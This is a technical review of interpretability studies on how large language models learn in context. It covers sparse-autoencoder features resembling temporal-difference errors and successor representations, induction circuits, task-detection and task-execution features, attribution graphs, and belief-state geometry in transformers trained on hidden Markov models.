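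δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′,:) − M(s,:)

M(s,:) ← M(s,:) + αδ

Here s′ is the next node in the walk, and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for node s and zeros elsewhere. This row takes the place of the reward, so the error δ has one entry for each node.

After about 100 moves, Llama predicted the next node about as well as possible. Its average accuracy was 24.3%, and the maximum is 25% because each of the four neighbours is equally likely. Two-dimensional plots of its activations looked more like a plot of the SR in later blocks. A linear classifier could also identify bottleneck nodes from about block 20 onwards, even in walks with new names, although predicting the next node doesn't require knowing which nodes are bottlenecks.

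For the SAE analysis, the researchers compared TD learning of the SR with a model that counts transitions. For every node, they found the feature that best matched the node's column in each model's table, and averaged the correlations. The average was 0.62 for the SR and 0.49 for the transition counts. It was 0.60 for the TD errors and 0.18 for a surprise signal computed from the transition counts. Comparing whole activation vectors, without SAEs, gave the same ranking.

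Even if Llama does represent the SR, it may not have learned it by TD. *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* writes the SR as

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

where T is the table of transition probabilities and I is the identity, which has a 1 for each node paired with itself. A model could therefore count transitions and compute the SR from the counts. The same question is open for people. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that researchers have often assumed that people learn the SR by TD, but have mostly not tested this against alternatives.

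The identity term creates a simpler problem. It gives each node extra weight in its own column, so a feature that only marks the current node would correlate with the SR. On this graph, if M has converged with γ = 0.99 and the walk visits all the nodes equally often, a feature that is active at one node and inactive at the other 14 has a correlation of 0.59 with that node's SR column, close to the 0.62 that Demircan and colleagues report. Its correlation with the node's column of transition probabilities is negative (−0.16) because a node is never its own neighbour.

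Llama must have information about the current node at the comma, since it can't predict a neighbour otherwise. The study used estimates of M that were still changing, so the correlation in its data would differ from 0.59, but its comparison still favours the SR over transition counts before Llama has learned anything about the graph. Removing the identity term would reduce this problem. *Event Memory and Narrative Dynamics* (2026) includes a comparison of representations with the SR that leaves out current-state identity. For the community graph, removing the term would lower the correlation of a current-node feature only to between 0.29 and 0.35, because walks often return to a node they have just left.

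The TD error has the same problem at the start of learning. If M begins at zero, the first errors only mark the current node. The surprise signal may be a weak alternative because it uses the logarithm of a probability estimated from counts. This logarithm becomes extreme when the probability is close to zero, so a few early transitions could dominate the correlation.

The researchers then zeroed the feature with the strongest TD correlation, in block 64, and Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. A guess that names a neighbour is right a quarter of the time, so the share of guesses naming a neighbour fell from about 97% to 76%. Zeroing the feature also distorted the community structure in block 65 and weakened the later correlations with the SR. But zeroing a feature that passed the walk's current node to later blocks could have the same effects.

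### When the signals appear

Demircan and colleagues recorded activations just before each choice, so they couldn't observe whether each outcome is followed by an error and then a revised estimate. In the two-step game, several tokens, including "Episode is over", come between the points and the next "pick", and Llama could have revised a value at any of them. The feature at "pick" might be a trace of that revision, or a summary that Llama computes when it has to choose.

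In the graph task, the lesioned TD feature is in block 64, but bottleneck nodes are already readable at block 20, and most accurately about halfway through the model. Earlier blocks can't use block 64's output, even from previous tokens, so this TD feature can't have produced the knowledge of the graph in the middle blocks. Weaker TD features in earlier blocks might have produced it, but testing this would require lesioning them.

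The study also doesn't test whether successive values follow the TD update rule, although it reports features for both Q-values and TD errors in the two-step game. The standard version of the game would suit such a test because its rewards stay fixed. Anyone who can reread the record knows a choice's reward after seeing it once, but a Q-learner with the researchers' learning rate of 0.1 needs many repetitions. If a choice always gives a reward of 5 and its value starts at zero, the textbook rule raises the value to 0.5 after one reward and 3.3 after ten. A value feature in Llama that reached its final level after the first reward would be evidence against slow, step-by-step updating. A correlation over a whole run can hide this difference because the feature and the Q-learner's value would both rise and then level off.

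### How specific were the lesions?

The lesions are the strongest part of the study because they show that Llama uses the chosen features. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction is unlikely to have caused the harm, because the control lesions used the same kind of reconstruction and did little damage.

The researchers chose control features for their low correlation with the TD error but didn't match their activation strength to that of the TD features. A feature that is almost always inactive correlates weakly with most variables, and setting it to zero barely changes the activation. Lesioning any strongly active feature might do more harm. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), a study of SAE features that predict a model's wrong answers on multiple-choice tests, uses randomly chosen active features as controls. Steering with the selected features changed answer preferences more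 than steering with the controls, but it rarely changed the final answer, and the direction of the effect depended on the steering method and the prompt's wording. For Llama, a fair control would be a feature of similar strength that tracks the latest points, the current state or the position in the record.

The multiplication by −10 is even harder to interpret. Zeroing a feature with activation z changes the activation vector by z along the feature's direction, while multiplying the feature by −10 changes the vector by 11z. Later blocks receive a vector unlike those they normally process, which could lower many correlations at once, whatever the feature represents.

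A feature that correlates strongly with a learning variable can also be needed for something as basic as producing a legal move. In a similar experiment, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, had models play a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. They trained SAEs on activations from Llama 3.1 70B and looked for the features that correlated best with uncertainty, which is high for elements the player has rarely used, and with empowerment, which measures how many new combinations an element makes possible. The best correlations were 0.73 in layer 2 for uncertainty and 0.55 in layer 72 for empowerment. Zeroing the empowerment feature reduced the model's already slight use of empowerment. Zeroing the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, which left too little data to analyse its strategy.

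Demircan and colleagues report no collapse of this kind, but worse play doesn't show that learning has stopped, because they applied the lesions before each choice, when Llama needs its estimates to act. They could separate learning from choosing by removing the feature only after Llama has found the best route. If its play then gets worse immediately, before any rewards change, the feature probably helps it choose.

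The results after the lesion in the graph task are also puzzling, because correlations with the TD error recovered within a few blocks but correlations with the SR stayed lower. Other copies of the error, or a fresh computation from the earlier text, would explain the recovery. But if the SR depended on the error signal, the SR might be expected to recover too. Perhaps too few blocks remained after block 64 for it to do so, or the lesion may have damaged the SR in some other way, for example by removing information about the current node.

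### Copying as a rival explanation

Demircan and colleagues ask whether their features could be produced by induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of a token and copy what followed. They suggest path patching, which tests particular connections inside a model, as one way to identify the circuit. Later work on a similar graph task suggests that copying can explain a good deal.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave Llama 3.1 8B random walks over a 4×4 grid of unrelated words. As the walk grew longer, the words' average activations came to form a grid. They took this as evidence that the model reorganises its representations to match the context. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposes a simpler explanation. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so copying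 a word that followed the current one earlier gives a valid next step.

Arditi tested this by switching off attention heads. The model normally put about 90% of its probability on valid next words. Removing the four strongest induction heads lowered this to about 60%, and removing the top 32 lowered it to about 40%. An induction circuit also needs previous-token heads, which copy information from each token to the one after it. Removing the top 32 of those lowered the probability to about 30%. Removing 32 random heads left it at about 85%.

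Copying can also explain the shape of the activations. A previous-token head adds information about the last word to the current one, and in a random walk the last word is always a neighbour. Arditi gave each word a random vector eᵢ and added the average of its neighbours' vectors:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) Σⱼ eⱼ

where N(i) is the set of neighbours of word i and the sum runs over that set. This single step was enough to produce a grid in a two-dimensional plot. It also bears directly on the SR, because the formula multiplies the vectors by I + T, which are the first two terms of the SR when γ is close to 1. In the community graph, a column of I + T has a correlation of 0.82 to 0.87 with the same column of the finished SR. So a feature that resembles the SR could come from mixing neighbouring tokens, without any TD error.

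Arditi didn't test the community graph or Llama 3 70B. The explanation also doesn't account for why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, since previous-token heads are active from the beginning of the text. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed walks over a grid and a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When each graph supplied about half the text, Llama 3.1 8B's activations showed both shapes in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that copying alone would produce a single blend. They also added the average difference between grid and ring activations to the activation at the final token of a ring walk. This moved the predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while a random vector of the same length and a vector made from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

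Their patching experiment is less convincing. Moving a late activation from a grid run into a ring run made the model favour grid neighbours, including pairs that had never appeared together in the ring run. But the grid run was 1,400 tokens long and almost certainly included those pairs, so the patch could have carried over an answer that induction heads had already copied. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about the graph operate together.

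Even if a model represents the graph as a whole, it may not use that representation. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori et al., 2026) found that models struggled to apply such representations in other tasks. Next-node accuracy can't reveal this problem, because a model can predict the next node by copying. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) therefore asks models for a node two steps away, and excludes questions whose answer appeared exactly two places before or after the starting node in the walk. Adding such questions to the community graph task would show whether lesioning the TD feature harms knowledge of the wider graph or only the prediction of neighbours.

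The two lead researchers of the Llama study have since found that induction heads can learn from the prompt. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), Saanum, Demircan and colleagues built texts by repeating short sequences, such as "b c a" and "c b a", in random order. The token after "c" depends on which sequence the "c" is in, so copying from every earlier "c" gives conflicting answers. In all the models they tested, some induction heads in later layers gradually learned to attend to the right sequences. Removing all the induction heads reduced two small Qwen2.5 models to chance and severely impaired a third, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

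Saanum and colleagues also found heads that help induction heads pick the right sequence. Some carry information forward from preceding tokens so that a later head can recognise the context. When the researchers removed one of them, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but almost never to those from the right context. Learning from the prompt in this way improves with experience and uses no TD error. The texts contained no rewards, so the result doesn't explain Llama's choices in the two-step game. But the best second choice in that game depends on the fruit, so the result suggests that the rival models should include induction circuits that take context into account.

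### Similar correlations in Gemma and Qwen

Demircan and colleagues repeated their analyses of behaviour, SAE feature correlations and the decoding of bottleneck nodes with Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, but did not report repeating the lesions. In the grid and graph tasks, the behaviour and correlations closely matched those of Llama. In the two-step game, Gemma and Qwen performed worse than Llama, and reinforcement learning models predicted their choices less accurately. The correlations of their SAE features with Q-values and TD errors were still similar to Llama's.

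The grid and graph results make it unlikely that the features are a quirk of one model. The two-step result is less favourable, because if the correlations stay the same when a model plays worse, they can't by themselves explain good play. Gemma and Qwen may compute TD errors but fail to use them when choosing. Alternatively, the correlations may come mostly from the record. Any model that reads it will represent recent points, the current fruit and the stage of the game, and a TD error depends on similar information. Lesions in Gemma and Qwen would help decide between these explanations. If removing the best-matching features didn't change the models' choices, that would show that TD-like features can exist without guiding behaviour.

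Llama 3 8B and a copy of Llama 3 70B with random weights would also be useful comparisons. The 8B model played roughly at chance, so if its features matched TD errors as well as the 70B model's do, that would suggest the correlations are weak evidence of learning.

No other group seems to have published a direct replication of the lesion experiments. Related work has moved towards studying single neurons. For example, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports neurons that encode TD errors while a model works through a problem.

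## Features that recognise a task from examples, and the circuits that join them

Examples in a prompt can improve a model's performance even if it learns nothing new from them. If the prompt contains "hot → cold" and "big → small", a model that can already produce antonyms only has to identify that as the task. On this account, the examples determine which of its existing abilities the model uses. Demircan and colleagues started from a learning algorithm and looked for its variables in Llama. Researchers studying task recognition start instead from tasks the model can already do, and they have traced how SAE features at different tokens influence one another.

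### Recognising a task or learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated task recognition from task learning. A model that only recognises the task uses the example inputs xᵢ and the labels yᵢ, but not how they pair up:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

A model can recognise a sentiment task from film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", even if many of the labels are wrong. In task learning, by contrast, the model learns a new mapping from the example pairs.

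The experiments covered three families of language models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification datasets. In one condition, the labels were random, so the models could rely only on recognising the task. In another, arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols replaced the labels and the prompt gave no instructions, so the models had to learn the mapping from inputs to labels. With random labels, even models with 350 million parameters beat chance, by about 10 points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT, but accuracy stayed flat with larger models and more examples. With arbitrary labels, large models improved as they saw more examples, while small ones hardly did. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones.

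Recognition alone therefore explains small models better than large ones. But Pan and colleagues caution that large models might use a more advanced form of recognition, connecting arbitrary labels to concepts they already have, for example by treating "7" as another word for "positive".

Recognition can also improve with examples, because each one can narrow down the task. A feature that becomes more active over the first few examples could therefore reflect either recognition or learning. But a model that only recognises tasks stops improving once it has identified the task, and it can't learn a new mapping from the examples.

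### From task vectors to a few features

Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) independently found that a single vector can encode a task. Researchers usually obtain this task vector by averaging the residual stream at the arrow tokens of many prompts for the same task. Adding the antonym vector at the arrow in "fast →" makes the model answer "slow", even though the prompt contains no examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt.

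In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) asked which features make up these vectors and what activates them. They studied Gemma 1 2B, an 18-layer model, on 23 tasks, including antonyms, translation, verb forms, capital cities and picking an item from a list of four. They trained their dictionaries on ordinary web text.

Passing a task vector through an SAE gave poor results. The vector is an average of many activations, so it differs from the single activations the SAE was built to encode. The SAE returned many irrelevant features, and its reconstruction was less effective at inducing the task. The researchers therefore used the SAE's code θ only as a starting point. Their algorithm, task vector cleaning, turns θ back into a vector, adds it at the arrow in prompts without examples, and adjusts θ to minimise

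−log p(correct answer) + λ‖θ‖₁

averaged over 24 word pairs. The first term keeps the features that help the model answer, and the second removes the rest. Cleaning cut the number of active features by about 70% without weakening the vector's effect.

Adding a feature can produce the right answer even if the model does not normally use that feature. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, an earlier post about the project, rates the cleaning method's faithfulness to the original task vector as low. Cleaned vectors sometimes worked better than the originals, and they also worked in much earlier layers. Cleaning therefore acts partly like fine-tuning, so its results need support from other evidence.

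### Features that carry out a task

Some of that support comes from ordinary text, where many of the cleaned features are active just before a word that completes the task. For example, one is active on "and" in "hot and cold", before the antonym appears. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. In prompts with examples, 90% of their total activation falls on arrow tokens. Cleaning starts from activations at arrows, which partly explains the 90% figure but not the pattern in ordinary text.

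The researchers then added single features at the arrow in prompts without examples, and measured how much the loss on the correct answer fell. Most features that strongly helped one task did little for unrelated ones. The main exceptions were translation tasks, which share a general translation feature and seem to need others to specify the language. The main heatmap of these results exaggerates how specific the features are, because the researchers rescaled the effects, set small ones to zero and left out features that were weak on every task.

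The researchers also subtracted one feature at every arrow in prompts with 32 examples, at a strength that lowered accuracy by at least 0.1 on some task. The effects were spread across tasks much more than when features were added, and features with no clear link to any task also lowered accuracy substantially. A feature can therefore be enough to start a task even if other features also support that task when the prompt contains examples.

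### How to compute a circuit over features

To find what activates the execution features, Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted sparse feature circuits, a method Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024. The circuit is a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges estimate how much one feature influences another. Besides SAEs for the residual stream, the graph needs dictionaries for what each layer adds, so Kharlapenko's team trained SAEs on the attention outputs and used transcoders for the MLPs. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the input.

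Unlike an SAE, which describes a vector, a transcoder approximates a computation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) explains that this lets us split the influence of one transcoder feature on a later one into the first feature's current activation and a fixed connection strength.

The method scores each feature by its indirect effect, which is the change in some measure m of the model's performance when the feature's activation changes from a to a′. Computing this exactly takes a separate run for every feature. Attribution patching estimates it from the slope:

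indirect effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

One forward pass and one backward pass give the estimates for all features. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the slope is 0.3, setting the feature to zero should lower m by about 0.6. The estimate is reliable only if m changes roughly linearly with the activation. The researchers compared the estimates with the effects of actually removing features and found poor agreement before layer 6. They searched only layers 10 to 17, partly for this reason and partly because earlier layers mostly process individual words. The circuit therefore excludes any processing of the examples before layer 10.

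A feature's effect can also depend on the token where it is active. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues that circuits that don't distinguish between positions miss interactions between tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues sorted tokens by role (instruction, input, arrow, output, newline and other) and gave each feature a separate node for each role. They measured the loss on every word pair except the first, rather than only the last, because copying from earlier examples dominated the prediction of the last pair.

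Each node's score is the sum of the feature's effects over all tokens with the same role. This keeps the graph manageable but loses information about how those effects change from example to example. The arrows in the second and sixteenth examples belong to the same node, so a feature whose influence grows with each example can get the same score as one whose influence stays constant.

To evaluate a circuit C, they ran the model with only the circuit's nodes active and computed

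faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with all the nodes removed. Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average of 0.6, which leaves a good deal unexplained. When the search covered only layers 11 and 12, 10 to 60 nodes were enough to reach the same score. Removing the most important nodes for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3 mostly spared the other tasks, apart from closely related ones.

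### Features that detect a task

The circuits also contained what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-detection features, which have 97% of their total activation on the output tokens of examples. In ordinary text, they are active on the word that completes a task. They are most effective in layers 10 and 11, just before the execution features in layer 12. To steer with one, the researchers gave the model a meaningless example, "X → Y", and added the feature at "Y". This typically helped the model do the matching task on the next word, with little effect on unrelated tasks.

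In the circuit, detection features at the outputs of earlier examples influence later arrow tokens through attention outputs, and transcoder features also help activate the execution features there. To test the connection, the researchers removed the strongest detection feature for each task while keeping attention patterns fixed, then measured the strongest execution features for every task. They show the effect sizes in a heatmap and report that the matching execution features were "substantially reduced", but give no average reduction. The connection was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. The detector for professions may be split into several features for particular words, such as "journalism", in which case removing one would leave the others in place.

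Some of these features may respond only to the kind of answer. The earlier post describes one, used for naming capitals, that is active on capital cities even when the text doesn't mention their countries. It would probably respond as strongly to "France → Rome" as to "France → Paris", and task recognition is defined by this lack of dependence on correct pairing. The antonym detector seems to depend more on the relation between words, since one text that activates it strongly lists a short-term target and then a long-term one.

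Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that separate detection and execution features make sense only if the model classifies tasks instead of learning them. Their choice of tasks favours classification. A model can't work out the capital of Peru from other countries and their capitals, so it must already know the answer. In the list tasks, the answer is in the prompt, but the examples still only have to show which item to pick.

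### Attribution graphs and fixed attention

Sparse feature circuits average over many prompts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a related method for single prompts. They trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When these features replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

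To study one prompt, the researchers add back the remaining reconstruction error and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at the values from the original run. The outputs then match exactly, and the input to a feature t is a plain sum over earlier nodes s:

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. Each term is an edge of the attribution graph. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Because each token has its own nodes, such a graph could show whether the tenth example affects the answer differently from the second.

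Matching the output doesn't guarantee that the graph describes the model's own mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. In a separate test, they made the same changes in the original and the substitute model, and the effects diverged more with each layer.

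Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, which creates a larger gap. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends on "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission makes the graph "essentially useless".

A graph that holds attention fixed can hide the central step of a learning algorithm. In Liang and Lai's SARSA layer, each TD error is an attention score. The graph would contain edges whose strength depends on those errors, but it would treat the errors as constants and not show how the layer computed them. In the game with the orange, it could show that the 5 points from episode 0 affected the choice, but not why the model read that episode instead of another. The test that linked detection to execution features has the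 same limitation, because it excluded any effect of detection features on which examples the model reads.

### Explaining where attention goes

Later work makes attention part of the explanation. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score, before softmax, is a product of two residual stream vectors, x at the current token and y at the token it may read. If an SAE writes x as a sum of directions uᵢ with activations aᵢ, and y as a sum of directions vⱼ with activations bⱼ, the score becomes

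xᵀWy = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + bias and error terms

where W combines the head's query and key weights. Each term in the sum gives the contribution of one pair of features. The researchers also compute how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. To keep this manageable, they use residual stream SAEs at every layer, so that no edge passes through a chain of heads. The cost is that influences through the MLPs are no longer linear.

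In the Aunt Sally text, a feature on "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt or uncle helps attract attention from the second "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that contributed most, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and removed this feature only where it affected those heads' attention scores. Haiku then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". Haiku also completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" with "grand". Suppressing the "opposite" features in the relevant queries made it predict French synonyms of "petit". The model's choice of operation can therefore affect its output through attention scores, and an analysis that holds attention fixed would miss this.

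The method explains each attention score but not the competition between tokens that softmax creates. Kamath and colleagues leave in-context learning to future work. The method could in principle split an attention score in the SARSA layer into a reward and two value estimates, the parts of a TD error. This would require dictionary features for those parts, but not for the error itself.

Other researchers are trying to make attention easier to trace. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds interpretable subspaces in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, and calculates their contributions to attention scores. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses a single forward pass, without a substitute model, to identify the signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention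 via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains a model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Explaining 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in GPT-2. However, the further training may change the mechanism under study.

### Does the circuit change as examples arrive?

Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report how their features change from one example to the next, what happens when labels are wrong, or how the features respond when the task changes midway. Other studies partly answer these questions.

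*PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that predict whether a set of examples will help. Hao and colleagues tried 32 sets of examples for each of 64 questions, and scored each feature by how well differences in its activation between sets matched differences in how much those sets helped the model. Using these scores to choose four examples for Gemma 2 2B gave an average accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 73.0% for choosing by overall similarity of SAE features and 69.9% for choosing at random. The features depend on the content of the examples, but many seem to represent topics or phrasing. For news classification, the top feature is active on phrases about business and technology. Activations were averaged over the whole prompt, so the results can't show whether a feature grows stronger from one example to the next, and the paper makes no causal claim for individual features.

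A detection feature could be equally active at every example even as the model combines evidence from all of them and becomes more certain of the task. In the small transformers of Gibson and colleagues, a linear decoder can recover the probability of each Markov chain from the averaged vector that identifies the chain. An average becomes more reliable with more evidence, but not necessarily larger.

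*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about new mappings. One of its tasks gives Gemma 2 2B arbitrary rules that it can't have learned in training, such as that "produce" and "smell" together call for the answer "find". The researchers looked for features that were active at the final token in at least 90% of prompts, whatever the rule, and found nine in one SAE. Removing all nine lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. As a stricter control than the one in the Llama study, they also removed other sets of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, which left an average accuracy of 93.6%.

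The nine features seem to help the model use rules from the prompt, but they probably don't store the rules. Several also appear in a task that requires copying from random sequences. Removing a feature of this kind usually shifts the output in different directions in different prompts, as expected if the feature helps retrieve whatever answer the prompt specifies. The selection rule also favours features that are always on, so it would have excluded a feature for one particular mapping or for an occasional error.

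The evidence on wrong labels is mostly behavioural, but *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate attention heads for recognition, which attend more to the example labels, and for learning, which attend more to the question. If that division is right, wrong pairings of inputs and labels should disturb the learning heads more than the recognition heads, and a detection feature that responds only to the kind of answer should stay active.

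*When Context Sticks* (2026) gives models examples of a linear rule followed by examples of a quadratic one. Errors on the quadratic rule increase with the number of linear examples and decrease with the number of quadratic examples. Averaging over all the examples would produce this pattern, because five new examples make up a third of the total after ten old ones but only a fifth after twenty. A learner that moves its estimate a third of the way towards each new example would be 87% of the way to the new value after five examples in both cases. This is evidence against a learner with large fixed steps, but not against one with very small steps or steps that shrink. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether any features lag behind the switch.

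Researchers could test this directly on the circuit in Gemma by prompting the model with eight antonym pairs and then eight French translations, and recording the detection features at every output and the execution features at every arrow. If detection features respond only to the example just completed, they should switch at the ninth example. The antonym execution feature should fade gradually if attention averages over all the examples, and faster if it favours recent ones. Repeating the experiment with arbitrary word pairs in place of French would show whether the same circuit can learn a mapping the model has never seen.

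## Features that carry beliefs about hidden causes

If the examples in a prompt switch from antonyms to French translations without any label, the current task is a hidden cause of the examples, and the model has to infer it. Its belief state would assign a probability to each possible task. In small artificial languages, researchers can calculate the correct belief state at every token, so they know what to look for in a transformer's activations. The search is harder in a large language model, because nobody knows the hidden causes or the correct beliefs in advance.

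### Revising a belief after each symbol

A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates a sequence of symbols from a state that an observer can't see. At each step the process moves to a new state, or stays where it is, and emits a symbol. For each symbol z, let T_z be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits z. If the observer's belief is η, a row of probabilities with one entry per state, the belief after seeing z is

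η′ = ηT_z / (ηT_z 1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to z. This is Bayes' rule with one addition, which is that the hidden cause may have changed since the last symbol.

Much of the research uses an HMM called Mess3, which has three states, each with its own symbol (A, B or C). At each step, it moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays in the same state. It then emits the resulting state's symbol with probability α and each of the other two symbols with probability (1 − α)/2. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, it stays in the same state 70% of the time and emits the resulting state's symbol 60% of the time.

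Suppose the observer starts with equal belief in all three states and sees an A. The belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The next symbol is B. The observer first allows for movement between states, which changes the probability of the first state to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.48, and that of each other state to 0.26. The observer then multiplies these by the probabilities that each state emits B, which are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, to get 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052. Dividing by their sum, 0.304, gives the new belief (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The observer now favours the second state, but the earlier A still makes the first state more likely than the third.

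The three probabilities are never negative and always sum to one, so every belief is a point on a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. The belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) lies 40% of the way from the centre to the first corner. The general name for this shape is a simplex, which is a line for two states and a tetrahedron for four. In Mess3, each symbol shrinks the whole triangle of possible beliefs into a patch nearer one corner. Plotting the beliefs for every possible sequence therefore produces a fractal of patches within patches.

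### Finding the triangle in a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this fractal in a small transformer trained to predict the next symbol of Mess3 sequences. They calculated the exact belief for every input sequence and used linear regression to predict it from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. The predicted beliefs closely reproduced the fractal.

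A regression on 64 numbers might produce almost any shape, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, different beliefs predict different next symbols, so a network that stored only its next-symbol predictions would show much the same triangle. The researchers therefore used a second process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The geometry was clear only when they combined the activations from all layers. By the final layer, the network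 can discard distinctions that don't affect the next symbol, so an SAE trained on one layer might find only part of a belief.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the same Mess3 network uses the beliefs that the regression decodes. They changed the activations so that the regression would decode a different belief, then checked whether the next-symbol probabilities changed to match. These changes had virtually no effect on the output, even though the ordinary regression decoded beliefs almost perfectly.

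The cause lies in how regression distributes its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the belief, σ² is the variance along it, n is the number of samples, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to 0. A direction with a covariance of 2 and a variance of 4 then gets a weight of 0.5, while one with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10. With λ/n at 0.1, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held more than 90% of the squared weight.

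With a suitable penalty, the regression reads beliefs less accurately, but changing the activations along its directions moves the output almost as Bayes' rule requires. The average squared error of these interventions fell from 0.21 to 0.002. The researchers used the interventions to choose the penalty but not to fit the directions. The network therefore uses a belief, although the most accurate readout points in the wrong direction. An SAE should be less prone to this mistake, because directions with almost no variance hardly affect its reconstruction error.

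*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* gives similar causal evidence from another task, where intervening on the internal belief shifted the outputs as Bayes' rule predicts. The residual stream in those networks holds a preliminary form of the belief, which the normalisation step turns into an approximate posterior. A dictionary trained on activations from before that step would have to represent the belief in a form that doesn't yet look like probabilities.

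Even a fully trained network may represent something slightly different from the exact belief. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) reports on 16 small transformers trained on Mess3 for ten times as long as those of Shai and colleagues. The belief readout error and the symbol prediction error both fell steadily. In one network trained ten times longer still, the readout error eventually rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts points out that a finite transformer can't express the exact posterior, so the network may be converging on a nearby representation that it can express.

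### How attention builds a belief

A transformer with a single attention layer can't work through the symbols in order. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, by Piotrowski and colleagues, derives the parallel update that such a network can make instead:

r = π + Σₛ [P(current state | zₛ) − π]

Here π is the belief before any symbols, and the sum runs over the symbols zₛ seen so far. Each term is a correction based on what one symbol alone shows about the current state. For Mess3, a symbol n steps back counts (1 − 3x)ⁿ times as much as the latest one, or 0.55ⁿ times as much when x is 0.15.

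After an A and then a B, the A contributes 0.55 × (0.267, −0.133, −0.133) and the B contributes (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133). Adding these to the starting belief of one third for each state gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), compared with an exact belief of (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The gap is larger for a long run of As, where the exact belief in the first state levels off at 0.82 and the sum reaches 0.93. An A changes the exact belief less when the observer already expects it, but the sum cannot account for this.

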